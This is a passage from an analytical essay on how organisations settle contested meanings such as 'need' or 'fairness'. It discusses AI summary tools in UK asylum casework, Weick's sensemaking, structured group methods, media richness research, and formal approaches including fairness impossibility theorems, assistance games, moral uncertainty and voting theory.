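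Open Rights Group also found that average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. This casts doubt on claims that the tools have sped up the system as a whole, but it does not show that they slowed it down, since staffing and the mix of cases also affect the number of decisions.

### Summarising a file and judging a claim

The Home Office stresses that its staff make the decisions. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible says that the summary tool was built on the "human in the loop" principle, under which a person reviews what the AI produces (Norris, 2026). Caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim and must still read all the evidence.

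Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reply that having a human sign the decision does not address what happens earlier. Both tools write new text that the caseworker reads before deciding, and this text can leave out important facts. Caseworkers do not have to check it against the original. The applicant, who is most likely to notice an omission, cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell applicants that it has used AI.

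Even a tool that only summarises asylum claims, without judging them, has to select the important facts, and importance depends partly on what persecution means. Suppose a woman describes one night in a police cell and then mentions that her children's school expelled them, that officials refused her a trading licence and that she stopped going to her temple. A summary that concentrates on physical danger would keep the night in the cell but might drop the rest. Even if every sentence in that summary were true, a caseworker would then lack the facts needed to consider whether the measures together amount to persecution, or whether she had been hiding her religion out of fear.

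To lower a summary's relevance score for omitting the most important facts, assessors need a view of which facts those are. A longer summary with page references would make omissions easier to find. The pilot version had no references because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple.

The time saved can also be interpreted in two ways. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes came from reviewing transcripts, and argues that caseworkers save time to the extent that they read the summary instead of the record. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that helped them navigate a case, and people can read faster when they already know the outline. The caseworkers interviewed said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are not always aware of such influence. A better test would be to give some caseworkers summaries that omit a known fact, then check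 whether the fact appears in their decisions.

### How much human decisions vary

Caseworkers' decisions without AI are a poor benchmark for accuracy. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports on British decisions and was written by the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration. In the year to October 2025, the Home Office's own assessors rated 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory, 40% unsatisfactory but probably correct in outcome, and 6% unsatisfactory and wrong. The Home Office put the satisfactory share at 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. In a separate check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, 37 lacked sufficient evidence.

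Practice also differed between offices. Some banned follow-up interviews when an applicant ran out of time, while others told staff to write to the applicant instead. One office regularly used a streamlined process for granting asylum, and another never did. Tuckett found that some caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers or had failed to explore important facts. A summary of such an interview, whether written by a person or a machine, cannot supply the missing information.

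Caseworkers typically left after about 11 months, so many had little experience. Some had used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office had not approved either for this. Removing the official tools would not necessarily bring back careful reading by caseworkers.

Quality scores do not show whether two people would decide the same claim differently. The best-known evidence on this is *Refugee Roulette* (2007), in which Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the records of individual US immigration judges. Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Courts there generally assigned cases at random, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

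Judges can differ because they disagree about whom to believe, which is a form of uncertainty, or because they have different ideas of how bad treatment must be to count as persecution. Some may also be careless. A single AI system with fixed settings could reduce all three kinds of variation, and an applicant facing the 5% judge might reasonably prefer it. But the system could be just as consistent if it treated everyone as the 5% judge would or as the 88% judge would. Its designers or its training data would determine which standard it applied.

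Training the system on past decisions would not avoid the choice. The label "granted" or "refused" combines what officials believed about each applicant with what they took the law to mean at the time. A model trained on British decisions made before July 2010 would have learned to refuse gay men who could stay safe by hiding their sexuality, and its predictions would have been accurate until the Supreme Court changed the test.

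## How people settle what a situation means

The UK Supreme Court settled the test for gay asylum applicants by issuing a judgment that lower courts had to follow. An aid agency usually has no such court, so its staff have to agree among themselves what a situation means, or at least agree enough to act. Karl Weick's account of organising describes how people do this.

### Enactment, selection and retention

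Weick took his outline from evolution, in which variations arise, some survive, and later generations inherit them. His version also has three steps:

1. Enactment: people notice part of what is going on and act on it, and their actions create some of the circumstances they then have to explain.
2. Selection: they try out interpretations and keep one that fits well enough to act on.
3. Retention: they store that interpretation in memories, files and routines, which affect what they notice next time.

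Weick called this process sensemaking, and Cappellaro and colleagues describe it as an attempt to reach a temporary consensus. For Weick, the chosen interpretation does not have to be correct. In a passage Cappellaro and colleagues quote, he and two co-authors write that people construct "a plausible sense of what is happening", which lets their projects continue.

The three invented refugee camps illustrate the steps. The agency has 600 treatments for 1,200 patients, and patients in Camp C are in the most danger but gain the least from treatment. Suppose the agency's medical coordinator and logistics manager meet with a nurse, chosen by Camp C's residents, to decide how to divide the treatments.

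Enactment began before the meeting. Two weeks earlier the agency opened a second clinic in Camp A, and recorded cases there rose from 400 to 600. The disease caused some of that rise, but some of the new patients had previously had nowhere to go. The coordinator also designed the clinics' reporting form, which records symptoms and outcomes but not how long patients took to arrive. The agency therefore helped produce both Camp A's high count and the lack of figures on delays.

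At the meeting, the coordinator proposes defining need as capacity to benefit, which would send everything to Camp A. The nurse replies that Camp C's patients benefit so little because guards hold them at the gate for days. The coordinator then proposes instead that the agency treat the patients at highest risk first and have a mobile team work inside Camp C, so that patients there get help sooner. The logistics manager finds a vehicle, and the group agrees on 300 treatments each for Camps A and C.

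Weick called an exchange like the one between the coordinator and the nurse a double interact, in which one person says something, another responds, and the first adjusts. Here it produced an option that nobody had listed. If earlier treatment raised the deaths averted per treatment in Camp C from 0.05 to 0.12, the agreed split would avert 66 deaths instead of 45. But nobody at the meeting knows whether earlier treatment would do that, so the plausible account the group has selected includes an untested forecast.

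Retention follows when the minutes record that "Camp C's problem is access" and the agency adds a question about delays to its form. In the next outbreak, staff will look from the start for patients whose access is blocked, which will help if the guards are still there. If the disease spreads through a contaminated well instead, staff could go to the gate first out of habit. For reasons like this, Weick recommended that organisations partly distrust what they remember.

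### Fewer rules and more rounds

Weick also held that the less clear the input, the fewer fixed rules people should use to interpret it and the more rounds of exchange they need. A rule tells staff how to handle a type of case, so they first have to recognise the type. "Pay any invoice under $500 without review" works because everyone can see the amount. A rule that sends medical problems to the health team and security problems to the security team is less useful for Camp C, where guards are making sick people sicker. If staff apply the rule anyway, whoever opens the message chooses an interpretation without discussing it.

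With fewer rules, more people can join the discussion and respond to one another. In each round, they may rule out an interpretation or discover that two people have been using the same word differently.

The early studies that Daft and Lengel cite give better support to the claim that equivocality leads to more rounds of discussion than to the claim that it leads to fewer rules. Gary Kreps found in 1980 that equivocal issues led to frequent cycles of feedback in faculty senate meetings. Linda Putnam and Ritch Sorenson found in 1982 that people pooled diverse interpretations when messages were equivocal, but also made more statements about rules than they did for clear messages. Daft and Lengel still conclude that organisations prescribe fewer rules in equivocal situations. Their conclusion and the 1982 finding could both be true if people who have no rule to follow propose new ones, which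 would make rule-making one of the ways people reduce equivocality.

Weick's advice is compatible with the case for written rules in rationing. The coordinator and the nurse need room to work out what "need" means. Once they agree, a written rule helps staff treat all 1,200 patients consistently.

### Delphi and dialectical inquiry

An open meeting can favour whoever speaks first or controls the budget. Daft and Lengel name two structured alternatives for equivocal decisions, the Delphi technique and dialectical inquiry. In both, people exchange opinions when no objective data can settle the matter.

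Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts. Panel members answer a written question separately and anonymously. An organiser sends them a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, with the reasons given for unusual answers. The members then revise or defend their answers. After a few rounds, or when the answers stop changing, the organiser reports the final median, the remaining spread and the arguments.

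Suppose eight panellists estimate the risk of death for an untreated patient in Camp C. Their first answers run from 5% to 40%, with a median of 15%. The doctor who wrote 40% explains that many of the patients are malnourished, and the median rises to 20% in the second round. The panel has shared a relevant fact without anyone having to contradict a senior colleague in public.

Delphi is less suited to a dispute over what the agency owes a persecuted group. If four panellists think Camp C should get 25% of the supplies and four think it should get 50%, the median is 37.5%, which neither side proposed. Further rounds may persuade someone, or they may just tire those at the extremes into agreeing. In a later variant, the policy Delphi, panellists present the strongest opposing arguments instead of converging on a figure. In either version, the organiser's wording can favour one interpretation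 before the first round begins.

Dialectical inquiry starts from a disagreement and makes it sharper. The input is a proposed plan and the data behind it. A typical version runs as follows:

1. One group lists the assumptions that would have to hold for the plan to be the right one.
2. A second group replaces the important assumptions with plausible opposites and builds a counterplan on them, using the same data.
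3. The groups debate in front of the people who will decide, and each explains the data in terms of its own assumptions.
4. The decision-makers work out which assumptions they accept and build a final plan on those.

For the camps, the first plan might send everything to Camp A. Both groups would learn that patients in Camp C reach a clinic four days after falling ill. The first group would cite the delay as a reason not to spend scarce medicine there, and the second as a reason to send a mobile team. The debate would show that the first plan treats the delay as fixed. It would also show whether the groups still disagree after they have dealt with the delay, perhaps because one thinks every patient deserves an equal chance.

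David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking in a 1986 experiment. Judges rated the recommendations from the dialectical inquiry groups more highly, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision. An agency that evaluated its meetings by how satisfied people were afterwards could therefore choose the method that produces worse recommendations.

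### Do unclear matters need face-to-face talk?

Daft and Lengel's ranking of media by richness leads to the testable prediction that rich media, such as face-to-face talk, suit equivocal tasks, because people can see each other's reactions and correct misunderstandings immediately.

The first evidence came from asking managers which medium they would use for different messages. Lengel and Daft (1984), in *Exploratory Analysis of the Relationship Between Media Richness and Managerial Information Processing*, collected 60 examples of messages that managers send, such as giving a subordinate five cost figures. Thirty judges rated how far the sender and receiver would have to change their perspectives to understand each other. A separate panel of 22 rated the richness of each medium from 0 to 100, giving face-to-face talk 100, the telephone 86, a formal memo 54 and a flier 17. Then 95 managers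 at a petrochemical company in Houston chose a medium for each message. The harder the judges thought a message was to understand, the more the managers preferred rich media.

Daft, Lengel and Trevino (1987), in *Message Equivocality, Media Selection, and Manager Performance*, reported the same pattern in a field study of middle and upper managers. They also found that high-performing managers matched the medium to the message more closely than low-performing ones did. This suggests that matching may improve performance but does not show it, because good managers may differ in many other ways. The company's personnel manager had picked the Houston managers, so they were not a random sample.

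Electronic messages made a harder test possible. El-Shinnawy and Markus (1992), in *Media Richness Theory and New Electronic Communication Media*, compared voice mail with email at the headquarters of an aerospace company. Voice mail should be richer because it carries tone of voice. Thirty-one employees who regularly used both rated 14 situations on a scale from 1 (strong preference for voice mail) to 5 (strong preference for email), with 3 meaning no preference. The researchers adapted the seven equivocal situations from Daft and Lengel's earlier work.

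| Situation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Telling a sensitive new employee that she mishandled a conflict | 4.35 |
| Presenting confusing changes in benefits to twenty subordinates | 3.71 |
| Getting a colleague to explain a complicated technical matter | 3.65 |
| Working out a personality problem with the boss | 3.35 |
| Clarifying an ambiguous instruction from the boss | 2.90 |
| **All seven equivocal situations** | **3.48** |
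| **All seven situations that called for facts or figures** | **4.05** |

The theory predicted an average below 3 for the equivocal situations, but employees preferred email for those too. The scores for the two problems with the boss were too close to 3 to show a clear preference. In interviews, employees said email let them think a message through, keep a record and carry on a long exchange. One said verbal cues "introduce distortions".

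The study was small and took place in one company. Neither medium allowed an immediate reply, so it provides little evidence about meetings. Some of the situations were also only loosely equivocal, since a complicated technical matter may have one correct explanation that the listener does not yet know. A manager might also choose email to criticise a sensitive employee because it avoids an awkward conversation, whether or not it helps the employee understand the message better.

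All three studies measured what people prefer or choose, whereas Dennis and Kinney (1998), in *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media*, measured how well people performed. Teams of two made decisions using either video or computer messages, and the researchers varied how many cues the medium carried and how quickly partners could respond. Participants noticed the differences in richness, but matching a richer medium to a more equivocal task did not improve the quality or speed of decisions, the change in consensus, or satisfaction with the communication. Media with fewer cues slowed people down, but more so on the less equivocal task, which is the opposite of what media richness theory predicts.

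Managers choosing between conversation and paper tended to choose conversation for messages that were hard to understand. The claim that this choice leads to better decisions has much weaker support. However, pairs in an experiment lack the rivalries and shared history of a real organisation, so face-to-face talk could still matter in a dispute between camp leaders who distrust each other.

Dennis, Valacich and colleagues later proposed media synchronicity theory in *Beyond media richness*, which separates passing on information from converging on a shared meaning. Most meetings involve both. The nurse might send the coordinator a written account of the delays before they meet, then talk through what the delays imply. AURA Lab's *Media Richness Theory*, a university teaching page, still presents the older theory as a useful baseline, but points to later work that questions whether text is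 always a poor channel.

The evidence also weakens Daft and Lengel's objection that computer systems are impersonal channels. If people can work out a disagreement by email, communicating only in text does not by itself prevent a language model from being a useful mediator.

### How agreement goes wrong

A group can end a dispute without anyone changing their mind. If the agency's director announces that need means deaths averted, the trucks can leave, but the nurse may still think the plan is unjust. Such an order may be reasonable when people would die during a delay, but recording it in the minutes as a consensus is misleading. The nurse may also say yes to a plan she would reject in an anonymous questionnaire, because her patients depend on the agency for medicine.

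The procedure for ending a dispute can also favour one side. Agarwal and Tanniru list consensus, simple majority and ranking the options as ways to make the final choice. Under majority rule with one vote per camp, Camps A and B can outvote Camp C every time. If the agency requires consensus, any camp can block a plan while patients wait. People also have to settle on a procedure, and those with the most power often choose it.

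Power does not always distort the result. In the Indonesian cash experiment, where the sums were small, invitation-only meetings were no less accurate than open ones.

Groups can also stop discussing a question before they have heard what their own members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in 1985 with groups of four students who had to choose one of three candidates for student president. The full set of facts favoured one candidate, but in some groups each member received only part of the evidence for that candidate. Those groups could have found the best candidate by pooling their information, but they usually chose someone else, apparently because they spent most of their time on facts that everyone already had. At the aid meeting, all three people know the case counts, but only the nurse knows about the guards. If the discussion starts with the counts and ends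 after ten minutes, the delays at the gate may never come up.

People can also sincerely agree on a false account. Weick's best-known example is the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in August 1949. A crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, expected to control the fire by ten the next morning. Weick argues that they kept this expectation as conditions got worse, partly because the foreman had stopped to eat and another man was taking photographs. When the fire turned towards them, the foreman burned a patch of grass and told the men to lie down in the ashes. Nobody did, probably because the order made no sense to them, and thirteen men died. Cappellaro and colleagues note that such disasters involve more than equivocality, since people may lose any sense of what is happening or what to focus on.

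The crew's first account was plausible and widely shared, but it was wrong about the fire. More discussion would have helped only if it had led someone to check. The account that the aid meeting agreed on could also be wrong, because it attributes the poor results in Camp C to blocked access. The agency can test that claim. If the mobile team reaches patients within a day and each treatment still averts only 0.05 deaths, the delay was not the main cause. Staff who have publicly backed the access explanation will have a reason to explain that result away, so before the team sets out, they should write down what would change their minds.

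No such test can show whether the agency should put the patients at highest risk first. People can still criticise that decision, for example because it relies on an inconsistency or because the meeting excluded people who would lose by it. Camps A and B had no representative at the meeting, and Camp B received nothing.

### When to leave a term open

Sometimes it is better to leave a meaning unsettled. Cappellaro and colleagues contrast older research, which treated ambiguity as an unavoidable part of organisational life, with newer studies of people who create it on purpose. These studies find that ambiguity can help mobilise people for a common cause. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg, whose 1984 article began this line of research, argued that a vague goal lets people with different views work together because each can interpret it in a way they support.

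Suppose a donor, a host government and the leaders of the three camps sign an agreement to "help the most vulnerable". The donor is thinking of refugee children, the government partly of its own poor citizens in nearby villages, and the leaders of Camp C of the persecuted minority. If they had insisted on a definition first, they might never have signed. With the vague wording, they can build a warehouse, repair the road and train nurses, which are useful under all three interpretations. Working together may also build enough trust for a harder conversation later.

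The vague wording stops working when the signatories must make a choice that depends on its meaning. Once the warehouse holds too little medicine for everyone, someone has to decide who is "most vulnerable". If the signatories do not, the decision passes to whoever fills in the delivery form or writes the software. That person may choose sensibly, but the villagers and the refugees will not know that anyone has made a choice, or whom to ask about it. The signatories could keep the vague term in the agreement and still name in advance the people who will define it when supplies run short.

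## Attempts to turn disagreement about meaning into numbers

Instead of naming people to define "most vulnerable", the signatories could try to resolve the disagreement by calculation. The case for doing so is a serious objection to the distinction between uncertainty and equivocality. On this view, equivocality is just uncertainty about what to maximise. Someone who cannot say whether "need" means danger or capacity to benefit is missing information about the objective. Optimisers already handle missing information about patients and roads, so they could treat the objective as one more unknown, collect evidence about it and choose the plan that does best on average.

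Przegalinska makes a related defence of algorithms in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, a reply to a critic who thinks AI makes organisations less rational. Przegalinska argues that the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need shows the need for better proxies, stronger audits and more careful problem formulation. In Przegalinska's view, the case doesn't count against using algorithms to allocate resources, especially since human organisations also fail to question their own premises. Both points are fair, but formulating the problem includes choosing a reading of "need", so it matters whether a formal method can make that choice or only organise it. The four methods to consider are satisfying every reading at once, inferring the goal from behaviour, giving each reading a probability, and voting.

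### Satisfying every reading at once

If a decision met everybody's definition of a goal, nobody would have to choose between the definitions. The best-known test of this idea concerns the meaning of "fair" in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and White defendants who received it did reoffend.

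Both sides were right about the data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why no adjustment to the score could satisfy them both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high risk.
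- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low risk.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the people in one group reoffend, but only a fifth of those in the other do.

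| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| **False positive rate** | **20%** | **5%** |

In both groups, the score labels 80% of reoffenders high risk, and 80% of its high-risk labels are correct. But in the group with the higher rate of reoffending, someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label. The court could equalise the false positive rates by labelling another 120 non-reoffenders high risk in the other group. Only half of that group's high-risk labels would then be correct, and a judge would have to know a defendant's group to know what the label meant.

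The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the high-risk labels are never wrong. Neither was true in Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Better records might narrow that gap if, for instance, police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, but the records would not establish which kind of error is worse.

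Li concludes that society must choose a definition of fairness and cannot delegate the choice to an algorithm. The identity proves that someone or something has to choose, but not that the choice cannot be delegated, because a program could follow a rule such as "always equalise the false positive rates". The algebra does not show whether a program has the authority to choose.

Several researchers dispute how much the result matters in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. If each of the three measures may differ by up to five percentage points between groups, many combinations meet that tolerance when the base rates are less than 20 points apart. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets that also suggest the conflict is smaller in practice than the theorem implies.

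Accuracy matters as well as tolerance. In the example above, where the base rates are 30 points apart, letting the lower-rate group's PPV and FNR each shift by five points still leaves the false positive rates about 13 points apart. But if the PPV rose to 95% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 4.2% and 1.1%, which is within the five-point tolerance. Better prediction can therefore shrink a conflict between two readings of fairness to an acceptable size, although people still have to decide that five points is close enough.

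Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets. When selecting Ukrainian school students by their maths results, they could satisfy all three measures for urban and rural students at most list lengths. For German, where the base rates were 27% and 9%, no length worked. Their program had every student's result when it made its selection, so the tests show whether a fair list exists, but not whether a model could find it without those results.

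Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, change the base rates instead. In their model, people decide whether to obey a rule partly according to the penalty a label carries. The institution first equalises the error rates by randomising some decisions, then adjusts the penalties until both groups obey equally often. All the measures then match, but two people with the same label may pay different fines because they belong to different groups, which many people would call unfair. Penn and Patty identify a broad set of circumstances in which the penalties can also be equal, but this is not possible in every case. The method would not help the refugee camps, because fines do not change how many people are ill.

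In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a more pessimistic result, that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Whenever the data for two groups differ, an algorithm that passes every test on the list will fail some other test. Adding well-chosen tests reduces the worst remaining violation but cannot guarantee that none remains. But the theorem counts any statistical difference between the groups as a possible violation, including many that nobody would consider unjust. Chouldechova's identity is more troubling in practice because people actually advocated both of the conflicting criteria.

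### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Another way to avoid writing down an objective is to let a program work it out by watching people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The robot begins with a set of possible goals and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as the person acts. Because the reward is shared, both gain when the robot learns the goal, so the person has a reason to teach it.

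In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 ≈ 47.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers near-indifference and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. By making one of each, the person gives up a little value at the start to send a clearer signal.

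This is the most successful form of the objection, because the robot treats the objective as unknown and uses evidence to reduce its uncertainty. The method also works on a large scale. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the players wanted. In simulations, a model of a human player working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, it placed or broke 158 and completed 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert.

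Two papers from 2026 make the inference faster. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one well-chosen action reveals the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal strategies. Both still assume that the person already has a goal.

That assumption suits the invented aid meeting less well than it suits someone building a house, because the medical coordinator changed the proposed definition of need after hearing about the guards. A robot trained on the coordinator's earlier decisions would have learned a goal that the coordinator no longer held. Designers also have to supply the set of possible goals. The Minecraft set is enormous, but every goal in it is an arrangement of blocks. If an aid robot's set contains "most deaths averted"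 and "equal chance" but omits "highest risk first", the robot will never learn that goal, however long it watches.

The robot also needs assumptions about how goals produce behaviour. Suppose a coordinator sends every treatment to Camp A every month. Three explanations predict these deliveries. One is that the coordinator wants to avert the most deaths and plans well. Another is that the coordinator wants to treat the patients at highest risk but gives in to pressure from Camp A's leaders. A third, perverse explanation is that the coordinator wants as many deaths as possible but always picks the worst plan for achieving that.

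Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any goal can explain any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. This holds even if a robot can predict everything the person will do. Preferring simpler explanations does not help, because some perverse explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. The robot also needs normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation alone.

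Armstrong and Mindermann add that people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions, and designers can build them in. In Minecraft, designers can safely assume that players mostly place the blocks they want. In an aid dispute, the disagreement may be about whether the coordinator is acting on principle or yielding to pressure.

When several people have different goals, the robot also needs a rule for combining them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples, maximising the sum of everyone's payoffs and maximising the payoff of the worst-off person. If one plan gives two people payoffs of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each, the first has the higher total but the second leaves the worst-off person better off. Even if the robot knew both people's payoffs exactly, someone would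 still have to choose the rule.

People who disagree also have a reason to mislead the robot. Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that, when people care mainly about what the robot will do later, any method that never rewards strategic behaviour and involves no randomness must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that this can be avoided if people earn enough of the total reward through their own work while the robot watches, because pretending to want something else then loses them too much of that reward. Refugees waiting for a delivery of medicine earn almost none of the reward that way, so they would have little to lose by exaggerating.

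### Giving each reading a probability

Philosophers have developed a method for people who know all the relevant facts but are unsure which moral view is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do, but not how to weigh future people's interests against those of people alive now. By default, they recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness:

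EC(A) = Σ P(Tⱼ) × cⱼ(A).

Here P(Tⱼ) is the probability that moral theory j is right, and cⱼ(A) is the strength of the reasons for option A if theory j is right.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) illustrates the rule with a lottery winner who wants to give money away. The winner thinks there is a 40% chance that the right moral theory is one that favours doing the most good, under which giving to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving to family scores 10. The winner gives the other 60% to a theory that puts family first, under which the charity scores 40 and family scores 60. The charity's expected score is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. Under this rule, the winner should give to the charity, even though the winner thinks the family-first theory is more likely, because much more is at stake if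 the other theory is right.

The answer depends on the units. Multiplying both of the family-first scores by 100 does not change that theory's advice, just as measuring a house in centimetres does not make it bigger. But the charity now scores 2,800 and the family 3,604, so the recommendation switches to the family. As Makins explains, the theories themselves provide no way to match their scales.

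The same problem arises in the invented case of the three camps. Sending all 600 treatments to Camp A averts 60 deaths, but the lowest coverage, meaning the share of patients treated in the worst-served camp, is 0%. Equal shares avert 49.5 deaths and give every camp 50% coverage. Suppose the agency gives even odds to "need means deaths averted" and "need means a claim to equal coverage", and let w be the number of deaths averted that one percentage point of lowest coverage is worth. Then:

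- All to Camp A scores 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30.
- Equal shares score 0.5 × 49.5 + 0.5 × 50w = 24.75 + 25w.

| Value of one point of lowest coverage (w) | All to Camp A | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 deaths | **30** | 27.25 |
| 0.21 deaths | 30 | 30 |
| 0.30 deaths | 30 | **32.25** |

The answer changes at w = 0.21. A better count of patients could change the 60 or the 49.5, but it could not determine w. The agency could survey people about how many deaths they would accept in return for fairer coverage, but it would still have to decide whose answers count.

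The calculation can still narrow the dispute. For someone who is 90% confident in the deaths-averted reading, the threshold rises from 0.21 to 1.89. If each party works out its own threshold and finds that equal shares is the better plan, they can all approve it without agreeing on w, the odds or the meaning of need.

MacAskill and colleagues also discuss variance voting, which avoids choosing w directly by rescaling each theory's scores to have the same spread. If the agency applies it to all three plans for the camps, including "highest risk first", a point of coverage is worth about 0.27 deaths, and equal shares win. If the agency replaces "highest risk first" with a plan that sends 500 treatments to Camp A and 100 to Camp B, the rate falls to about 0.19 deaths, and sending everything to Camp A wins. Whoever drew up the list therefore changed the result by swapping one plan that could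 not have won for another.

Makins proposes a different solution, in which decision-makers ask how much they would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Their own desires then serve as the common scale. This works for the lottery winner, who has one set of desires, but an agency would still have to decide whether to use the desires of its director, its donors or the leaders of Camp C.

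The probabilities have a similar problem. Moral uncertainty describes one person who is unsure, whereas each camp leader may be certain of a different answer. "Even odds" might then mean only that half the people hold each view. Even people who agree may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that when an AI has to serve several values without such a rate, some options remain incommensurable even after all uncertainty and disagreement are resolved.

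Some moral views also do not come with scores. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which forbid certain acts without ranking them. The Red Cross ban on discrimination is a similar rule. Researchers can sometimes work around the lack of scores. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), combining ethical frameworks has become popular in AI research because no single one seems to suit every situation. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people rank moral theories by priority. In its example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin and an absolute rule favours waiting, so no single plan is best under both. If people rank one theory above the other, the planner follows that ranking. Otherwise, it needs a further method for choosing.

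### Putting it to a vote

Voting requires neither probabilities nor a common unit, because each voter only has to rank the plans. But the result may not be a ranking at all. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on the plans for the camps:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, who count deaths | Most deaths averted | Equal chance | Highest risk first |
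| Community leaders, who want every camp included | Equal chance | Highest risk first | Most deaths averted |
| Nurses, who think a lottery ignores medical facts | Highest risk first | Most deaths averted | Equal chance |

Two of the three groups prefer "most deaths averted" to "equal chance", two prefer "equal chance" to "highest risk first", and two prefer "highest risk first" to "most deaths averted". Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair puts two plans to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the third plan always wins. Another survey would not break the cycle, because everyone's preferences are already known.

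In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting avoids cycles if everyone can place the options on one shared scale and prefers those closer to their own favourite. Discussion before a vote can therefore help prevent cycles even if nobody changes their favourite, as long as people come to agree on how the options differ.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

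- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The Borda count, for example, breaks the last condition. With three options, it gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Suppose three officials use the analysts' ranking and two use the community leaders'. "Equal chance" wins with 7 points, against 6 for "most deaths averted" and 2 for "highest risk first". If someone withdraws "highest risk first", "most deaths averted" wins by three votes to two, even though no official has changed their mind about which of the two remaining plans is better.

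How much Arrow's theorem matters is open to dispute. Uhlmann (2023), in *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, accepts the proof but denies that it shows ordinary ideas of a fair election to be inconsistent. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) notes that theories of fair allocation obtain positive results by relaxing Arrow's limit on information, which allows them to use more than rankings. Voters could, for instance, rate each plan from 0 to 100. But a community leader's 80 and a nurse's 80 may not mean the same thing, and adding them requires another exchange rate that no data can determine.

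To train a language model, developers commonly ask many people which of two answers is better, then use all the choices to fit a single score for each answer. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure effectively applies a voting rule called the Borda count when people judge by different standards and the data do not record which standard each person used. With a single score, an answer that everyone finds mediocre can look the same as one that half the people love and the other half reject. The researchers proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can recognise possible disagreement from a wide range.

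## What language models do with contested terms and vague goals

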